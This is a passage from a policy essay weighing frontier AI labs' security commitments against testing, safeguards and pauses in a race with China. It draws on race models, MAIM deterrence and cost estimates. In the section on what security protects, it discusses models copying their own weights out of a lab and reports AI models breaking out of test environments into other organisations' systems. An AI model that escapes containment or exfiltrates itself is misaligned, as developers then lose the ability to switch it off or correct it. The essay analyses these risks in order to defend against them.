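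They also consider what happens if the eventual loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Both states then spend less on safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. For AI, this would mean that a Chinese lab could cause an accident even while well behind, and a longer Western lead would not prevent it.

### When it helps to hide how close the race is

Security can change what rivals know as well as how far behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases. For two teams at the model's highest enmity, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

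| Range of possible capabilities | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Teams that know each other's strength cut corners on safety when the race is close. If each team knows only its own strength, a strong team expects to win, so it can be careful. This favours secrecy about capabilities, but the result depends on the teams being very hostile to each other. Openness can be safer when they are less hostile and differ little in capability.

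Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is also safer when the race is not very decisive. For the values they plot, which include high enmity, openness is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, while one that learns it is close may abandon its precautions. In a less decisive race, states gain little from cutting corners even when they know the race is close.

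They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles it had, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the claims, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They illustrate the danger of openness with the space race, because the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were behind but close enough to compete. These cases help explain the theory, but a few chosen examples can't test it.

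AI may now be a fairly decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is high when researchers know how to turn effort into progress, and Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power put into an AI system and its benchmark performance. The gap with China is also small and fairly public. If enmity is high too, this is the dangerous combination in the model, and a wider gap would make the race safer.

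Protecting weights could widen the gap without hiding it, because a lab can publish a model's test results while keeping its weights secure. If a lab instead hid the existence of a strong internal model, China might overestimate the American lead and give up, or assume the worst and race harder. None of these race models includes theft, so they can be used to compare a narrow lead with a wide one but not to estimate how much a given security measure improves safety.

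### How a shut-out rival might react

A follower that can't copy may take more risks to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each can wait until it knows how to use the technology safely, or use it early and risk a disaster that harms both. A follower with little chance of winning waits, and so does one that is only moderately hostile. A very hostile follower that is close enough to have a chance may use it early. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up.

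This contradicts the conclusion of *Racing to the Precipice* that a bigger lead is always safer. In that model, everyone acts at once and the highest score always wins, so the follower can't win by surprise. Stafford and his co-authors let the follower move early with a version of the technology it doesn't fully understand. If they are right, a Western lead could be long enough to frustrate Chinese labs but too short to make them give up. Nobody knows whether an eight-month lead is in that range, but China has capable labs and strong reasons to keep competing.

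Aschenbrenner fears the opposite, that a successful theft would start the most reckless race of all. He and *Safety Not Guaranteed* disagree partly about what a rival does once it has caught up. He expects it to keep rushing to get ahead, while in the paper it has less need to take risks.

A rival could also try to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call their theory of how this would work Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a country that tries to dominate the world through AI to frighten its rivals, because it could either keep control of the AI and dictate terms to everyone else, or lose control and put everyone in danger. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it is finished, and the threat of sabotage to make each country hold back.

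Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of possible attacks, each more severe than the last. A state would start by spying on staff and their devices. It might then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data so that the model turns out worse than expected. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally a wider conflict. They think no country can reliably prevent all of this. Putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be exposed to insiders and hackers.

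They therefore compare strong defences for AI projects to the missile shields that the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972. Each feared that a shield would let the other attack without risking retaliation. A data centre that nobody could sabotage might cause the same fear, since its owner could seek dominance without risking interference. They want countries to agree not to build such defences.

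They support much less security than SL5. They want labs to protect model weights and research ideas against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, which is close to the aim of RAND's SL3. They call security against a superpower "implausible". It could take years of extreme effort and drive away the Chinese researchers who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and it would make sabotage more likely. They also think publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists could then use it too.

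In their example of the ladder, stealing a model's weights is on the same rung as covert attacks on its training. They don't say that theft makes the world safer, but it does end the monopoly that the other side fears. China has less reason to destroy the best American model if it expects to copy it. Security that prevents copying but not sabotage could therefore make sabotage more attractive.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. An isolated network with vetted staff would make both harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if labs became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

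This objection mostly does not apply to ordinary security, because a determined state could still get past it. For the same reason, ordinary security does less to protect the lead against such a state. The objection is strongest against SL5, the security level that would do most to keep China out.

MAIM also has weaknesses. A lead of a few months in today's models doesn't look much like a bid for world domination, and China may not know when it has become one. A state might also misjudge an attack or retaliate more violently than the attacker expected. Karnofsky suspects that labs will remain fairly vulnerable to sabotage if powerful AI arrives soon, so making them somewhat less vulnerable could still be good. MAIM is therefore a weak argument for leaving a lab unprotected, though it does give good reason to tell China what a heavily defended project is for.

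### What secrecy does to scrutiny and cooperation

To use a lead well, a lab has to notice when its models are dangerous. People outside the company often find problems that its staff have missed or would rather ignore, but strong security makes it harder for outsiders to look for them. A researcher who can't see how a lab trained a model may be unable to tell whether the lab's safety tests are informative.

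The main reply is to give a few trusted outsiders access. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of its risk reports if a model could automate AI research and the public version leaves out a lot of important information. The reviewers see almost everything and must have no financial interest in the company. They have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the company's omissions were reasonable, and may criticise the company as long as they don't reveal its secrets.

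Amodei wants to place evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei also wants legislation to require them, and says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has recommended similar steps for the industry.

A small number of evaluators would add little risk of leaks. In the earlier example of a secret that 50 people know, ten evaluators would raise the yearly risk of a leak from about 5% to about 6%. Credibility is the harder problem, because an evaluator who finds something alarming can give the public a conclusion but perhaps not the evidence, and because Anthropic chooses its own outside reviewers, though a trust that helps govern the company must approve them. Vetted evaluators are much better than no outside scrutiny, but they can't replace hundreds of independent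 researchers who are free to try things nobody planned.

Secrecy can also stop useful safety research from spreading. Amodei hopes that other companies will adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. But labs can't always publish their safety methods while keeping their capability methods secret, because some methods improve both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of RAND's examples of a valuable algorithmic secret, makes models both more useful and better behaved. If labs keep such methods secret, each may have to rediscover how to make its models safe. Chinese labs would also learn less about safety, and their accidents could harm the West too.

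The problem would be most acute in an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would want proof that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model, but neither would want foreign inspectors to learn how its own models work. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements, even though secrecy often reduces risk in their model.

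Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code and commands at a data centre and report only whether the site was obeying the rules, whereas a human inspector might remember secrets and pass them on. They call the idea speculative, and both countries would have to trust the inspector. But it shows that secrecy and verification need not always conflict. An inspector could even check the detailed records a lab keeps to catch spies.

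Amodei wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the incident hotline the two governments have set up. This approach is close to Karnofsky's idea of negotiating from a position of strength. It will work only if China believes the lead is meant to help reach an agreement rather than avoid the need for one.

### Power inside a closed lab

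Even if a lead protected the world from misuse of AI by Beijing, whoever held the lead could still misuse AI themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a state with a monopoly on very powerful AI could build a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. Concentration of power is also the AI risk Karnofsky cares about most. Compartmentalization means few people understand everything a lab is doing, so fewer employees can object if its leaders misuse a powerful model.

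Security can also reduce this danger if it applies to a lab's leaders. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that labs control or monitor all employees and contractors, including the chief executive, so that none of them can get around the rules on internal use. Requiring several people to approve access to the weights would hinder a rogue executive as well as a spy.

Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry, not a promise of its own. It plans to use AI to search its development records, which could help, and it lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. These measures help only if the people who receive the warnings can act against the company's leaders, and protecting a lab from foreign spies does not give them that power.

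## Whether security is the easiest commitment to defend under competition

A lab that guards its model weights is protecting its own property, often the most valuable thing it owns. It is unclear whether this counts as restraint, which is supposed to require a lab to give something up, or why a lab should have to promise something it already has good commercial reasons to do. Both answers depend on who is harmed when someone steals a model.

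### Why a lab would promise to protect its own property

Security burdens a lab, mainly by slowing its research, but people outside the company get much of the benefit. If a thief takes a model, the lab may lose customers and part of its lead. Its country may also lose a military advantage, and other people may be harmed if the thief uses the model to write malware or design a weapon. A lab that considers only its own losses will stop improving its security too early.

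Suppose a security measure costs a lab $200 million, including lost research time, and cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $1 billion, the measure saves the lab $100 million on average, so a lab that cares only about its own finances won't adopt it. If the theft would also cost everyone else $4 billion, the measure saves $500 million on average in total, which is more than it costs. A lab that promises to adopt it anyway is exercising restraint, because it gives up a net $100 million for other people's benefit.

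*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes the same problem in other American industries. For example, more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and the site's owner would suffer only part of the harm from sabotage. The federal government therefore made owners protect these sites. The study adds that AI labs in particular may hold back on security if they think their competitors are doing so. Common standards help because each company can expect the others to accept the same burden.

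A public promise can have a little of this effect without a law, and it also helps inside the company. Karnofsky found that Anthropic's policy got most of its force from staff knowing that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it.

Security becomes restraint when it goes beyond what a purely self-interested lab would do. Such a lab would still adopt two-factor logins, locked server rooms and much of SL3, because theft by a competitor or a disloyal employee hurts it directly. At SL4 and SL5, a lab slows its own research to stop theft by states, even though that theft might never lose it a customer. This restraint is still mild in one respect, since it limits how a lab works but not how capable a model it may build.

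A promise that is easy for a lab to keep is weak evidence that it would keep a harder one. Suppose half of all labs are careful, meaning that they would make real sacrifices for safety. If nearly every lab would promise ordinary security, an outsider learns almost nothing from that promise about whether a lab is careful. If 60% of the careful labs but only 10% of the others would promise SL4 on their own, a lab that makes that promise has an 86% chance of being careful, up from 50%.

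In February 2026, Anthropic kept its promise of ordinary security but dropped the promises that might have forced it to stop. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the risks serious. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and justifies releasing the model anyway.

### What security protects apart from the lead

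A lab that rents out a model keeps some control over how people use it. It can watch for misuse, close accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's study of weight security, told 80,000 Hours that none of these defences matters once the weights are stolen, because the thief can remove the refusals and run the model unmonitored.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a stolen model to an open-weight one, but potentially without any of the precautions taken before an open release. A developer who plans to publish a model can prepare by, for instance, removing dangerous material from the training data. A developer who expects to keep a model private may rely instead on monitoring, which no longer works once the model is stolen. The thief also has no reputation with customers to protect. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could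 redistribute an unrestricted version at scale, in which case criminals who could never have broken into the lab would also get the model.

Stolen weights lose their competitive value as better models appear, but they can stay dangerous for longer. Nevo says that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it matters little that the company has a more capable one a few months later. Security may therefore do more for safety than for maintaining the Western lead over China.

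But this benefit also ends once an equally dangerous model is available for free. A free model matched Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits within about five months. That delay gives software companies time to fix many flaws. It is much less useful against biological weapons, because defences such as disease surveillance and medical stockpiles take years to build, as Anthropic (2026) points out in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments.

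Ordinary security provides much of this protection, since SL3 is meant to stop criminals and disloyal employees. SL5 also protects against states, which might use a stolen model to attack other countries or guard their copy so badly that terrorists steal it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that theft complicates international coordination. An agreement to limit a dangerous model has to include everyone who has a copy, and the other parties may not know that a thief has one.

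Security can also stop a model from copying itself out of the lab without permission. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a company's internally used model as a possible insider threat. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that a copy outside the lab would be serious because the developer would no longer control it. The lab could not switch it off or correct its behaviour.

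In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and got into other organisations' systems. This is different from a model copying out its own weights, but it makes that possibility harder to dismiss. A cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model is trying to move the weights. But a model that writes a lab's code can do great harm without leaving the lab's systems, so security is only a partial defence against it.

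### How other commitments compare

Security is one of several commitments a lab could choose to defend. The lab can also test its models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. It can add safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and monitoring, or pay for alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. It can protect its models from tampering. It can promise a conditional pause, which would stop development if a stated danger appears.

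The table compares these commitments on five questions that matter under competition. The entries are rough judgements because nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Commitment | Effect on the lead over China | Value if one lab adopts it alone | Direct safety benefit | Can outsiders check it? | Political support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security (SL3) | Neutral to slightly positive | Moderate against criminals, low against China | Keeps dangerous models from most criminals | Partly, through auditors | Broad |
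| Protection against top state attackers (SL5) | Negative now, possibly very positive once AI does most AI research | Low, unless the lab is well ahead | Keeps dangerous models from states too | With difficulty | Broad in principle, untested at full cost |
| Testing and risk reports | Slightly negative | High | Indirect: reveals dangers but doesn't remove them | Mostly, for released models | Broad |
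| Safeguards against misuse | Slightly negative, more so if strict | Moderate | High for customers' misuse, none after a theft | Mostly, by trying to get round them | Broad |
| Alignment research | Unclear, since it can also improve products | High if published | Potentially very high, but uncertain | Partly | Few opponents |
| Protection against tampering | Probably positive if sabotage is a real threat | High | High | With difficulty | Probably broad, but less discussed |
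| Conditional pause | Negative | Low if rivals are close | High while it lasts | Delayed releases yes, halted training rarely | Narrow |

Testing does better in the column on adopting a commitment alone than one might expect. If one lab finds that its model can help to make a biological weapon, governments learn what other labs' models will probably be able to do soon, even if no other lab runs the test. Other companies can also use published alignment methods. Safeguards against misuse, like security, achieve less when only one lab adopts them, because a criminal whom one model refuses can try an equally good model with weaker safeguards. When several labs have similar models, securing only one of them does little against Chinese theft, though it helps more against tampering.

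### Testing costs little too

The claim that most safety measures help China is much stronger for pauses than for testing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law would cost. These mainly required large companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

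Alexander put the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work and compared this with at least $25 billion to train a model like GPT-6, which makes testing about a thousandth of the cost. People at AI labs told him 1% was more realistic, because testing also adds complexity, staff and delay. He thought the next round of demands, including outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

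He put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Raising training costs by 2% would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one. By his conversion, that would shorten the lead by only three to six days.

The catch-up model used earlier gives a less reassuring answer, because a slowdown continues year after year. If testing slowed research by 2%, an eight-month lead would settle at about 7.5 months. Ordinary security that slowed research by 1.6% and stopped half of all theft would leave the lead at 9.0 months if theft accounts for 30% of leakage, but at 8.0 months if it accounts for 10%. Security could therefore leave the lead two to six weeks longer than testing would.

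Alexander's estimate covers light rules, but safeguards for more dangerous models can cost far more, as OpenAI found with its monitoring in August 2026. A lab may accept that cost because the alternative is to keep the model switched off, but the cost is then large enough to matter in the race.

Alexander thinks chip policy matters much more to the lead over China than safety rules do. He cites IFP projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped and ten times as much if it continued, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. He finds it inconsistent that some opponents of safety rules, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, worry about losing to China but also want to loosen chip controls. Someone who cares about the lead should judge all policies by their effect on it, and few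 safety measures damage it as much as large chip sales would.

Alexander also argues that safety rules might help America stay ahead. His main example is SB 53, which he calls the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation in force. He probably overstates how much the law helps, since it doesn't require protection against nation-states. His point about chips that report their location is stronger. Safety advocates want these chips for monitoring a future international pause, but location reporting would also make the chips harder to smuggle, so security isn't the only safety measure that might lengthen the lead.

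### Why outsiders find security hard to check

Labs keep the details of their security private because a full description would help an attacker. A spy who knew which people can approve access to the weights would know whom to bribe, and a list of unfixed flaws would be even more useful. But the same secrecy protects a lab with poor security from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason a lab has for it. A lab that has reported no thefts may have failed to notice one.

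In its framework for governments, Anthropic suggests that companies describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. Companies would also hire specialists to try to break in, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness the specialists found and whether they had been fixed. A company would have to report the theft of a model's weights to the agency within 15 days of discovering it. This requirement would make it harder for a company to keep quiet about a theft that hurt others more than itself.

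An agency can only do this well with enough capable staff. Mitch and colleagues found that the office policing the security of American health records had at one point shrunk to 60 investigators while complaints and breaches rose. In the payment card industry, some of the automated scanners companies used to prove their security missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses still got certificates. Checking a defence against Chinese intelligence would be much harder than checking for known flaws, and a certificate from a weak inspector could give false reassurance.

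Testing is easier to verify for models that the public can use, because independent researchers can repeat many of a company's tests and anyone who gets past a model's refusals can show how. This advantage is smaller for models that a company keeps to itself. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's risk reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself, and that outsiders review them only in narrow conditions.

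### Who supports security, and who supports the alternatives

Rob Wiblin suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that strong cybersecurity for advanced models could attract a broad coalition. People worried about national security want to keep dangerous technology from terrorists and rival states, and people worried about human extinction want to keep it from almost everyone. He guessed that most others would be neutral at worst. His guest, Tantum Collins, who had worked on AI policy at the White House and DeepMind, agreed.

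But security is not the only commitment without natural opponents. Wiblin made the same point about alignment research, and Collins agreed again. Wiblin knew of nobody who really objected to such research, though some might think it a waste of resources.

Security appeals especially to people who see AI mainly as a contest between states. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) argues that disclosure and oversight are not enough, and that the country should treat labs working on potentially superintelligent AI as strategic national assets. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 members of both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance for companies on resisting distillation. One sponsor complained that American companies pay enormous sums to stay ahead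 while distillation rewards stealing, an argument that doesn't depend on believing AI is dangerous.

By then, other commitments had also gained support across party lines. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined more than a dozen other organisations in asking the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. In their letter, they did not specifically ask for protection against theft.

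Congress was considering stronger measures too. Senate negotiators wanted the power to block unsafe models, though their draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A House proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). These proposals show that support for stopping AI under some conditions is no longer fringe, although an emergency shutdown is different from a voluntary pause.

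These were proposals, and sponsoring a bill is much easier than passing one. Seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety were Republicans. Smalley considered that share notable because the White House had steadfastly opposed regulation (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). President Trump has preferred voluntary promises. At the end of September, he and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a set of safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The plan focused on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), so a lab that defends outside audits in Washington can now cite a document the president signed.

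Support for security is also easier to find before anyone has to give something up for it. Politicians who want to stop Chinese spies may not want labs to lose foreign researchers or slow down their work. Even rules that have been in force for years can lapse. The law behind the federal security rules for chemical sites expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce them.

### Different answers for SL3 and SL5

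For someone who cares only about staying ahead of China, ordinary security is probably the easiest commitment to defend. A lab can argue that SL3 leaves the lead unchanged or even lengthens it slightly, whereas testing and misuse safeguards shorten it a little and a pause shortens it a lot. Protection against tampering has a similar advantage if China is likely to attempt sabotage.

Someone who also wants a large safety benefit relative to the burden on labs has less reason to favour SL3 over testing. Testing is about as light a burden, does more good when only one lab adopts it, and is easier to check. It can also lead to other precautions, since a lab has to know that a model is dangerous before it can decide how well to guard it. SL3 has a more direct effect, though, because it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, while a test only reveals what they could do with it.

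SL5 is much harder to defend at present. For a single lab, promising to reach it soon could amount to promising to pause, and equally good models might still be stolen from its competitors. The case for SL5 becomes much stronger if AI takes over AI research and China has the chips to exploit a stolen model. SL5 might then protect more of the lead than any other commitment on the list.

Even then, the case for SL5 is strongest when every leading lab has to meet it. Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of governing AI security and rated only government-enforced standards as capable of defending against states. They also expected these standards to burden the industry most. Voluntary certification by an industry body would burden companies less, but the body would probably set weaker standards to attract members.

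### Whether security crowds out other commitments

A lab might offer security as a substitute for commitments it likes less. It could promise to keep its models from China and get credit for being responsible, while declining to promise outside audits or a pause. Justifying security by saying that America must win the race could also do harm, because it gives politicians who accept that argument a reason to oppose anything that slows American companies down.

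Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang told the new president that America had to win the "AI War". In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. A safety advocate who uses the race with China to argue for security may strengthen that argument for people who want no other safety measures.

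There is little sign so far that security has pushed other commitments aside. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while keeping its ordinary security, but it also began to publish risk reports. In its framework for governments, Anthropic calls for security, testing, outside evaluators and some way to block or deter the release of very dangerous models. The companies' agreement with the White House was about audits and internal controls. But these measures burden labs less than a long pause would, so they don't show whether labs would choose a burdensome safeguard over an easy promise of security.

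Supporters of security reply that other safeguards depend on it. Anthropic argues that safe deployment isn't enough if a thief can take the model or copy it unnoticed. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that in almost every story where AI goes well, nobody evil steals the weights. If the government required a licence to train advanced models, he would make security the condition for getting one.

An example shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose a lab's safeguards block 99% of attempts at serious misuse, but there is a 20% chance that someone steals the model, removes the safeguards and passes it to anyone who wants it. A person who intends harm then has about a 21% chance of getting the model's help. Improving the safeguards to block 99.9% of attempts lowers that chance only to about 20%, while cutting the chance of theft to 5% lowers it to 6%. If the chance of theft were already 1%, though,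 the same improvement in safeguards would cut the chance of getting help almost in half, from 2.0% to 1.1%, and the lab should probably work on safeguards next.

A developer may need strong security to be cautious. AI Lab Watch argues that if a rival can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up research, the developer can't give safety much priority without being overtaken. It considers the SL3 to SL4 protection in companies' published plans very inadequate for such a model, though it accepts that labs don't need stronger security yet.

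Other safety work depends only partly on security. A theft defeats refusals and monitoring, but test results remain valid. If a lab has published evidence that its model can help to build a weapon, governments can still use that evidence after the model is stolen, and may need it more. Alignment research also remains useful, because a thief wants a model that follows instructions and has little reason to train that away. And if a model has dangerous goals of its own, securing its weights doesn't prevent it from causing harm while the company is using it.
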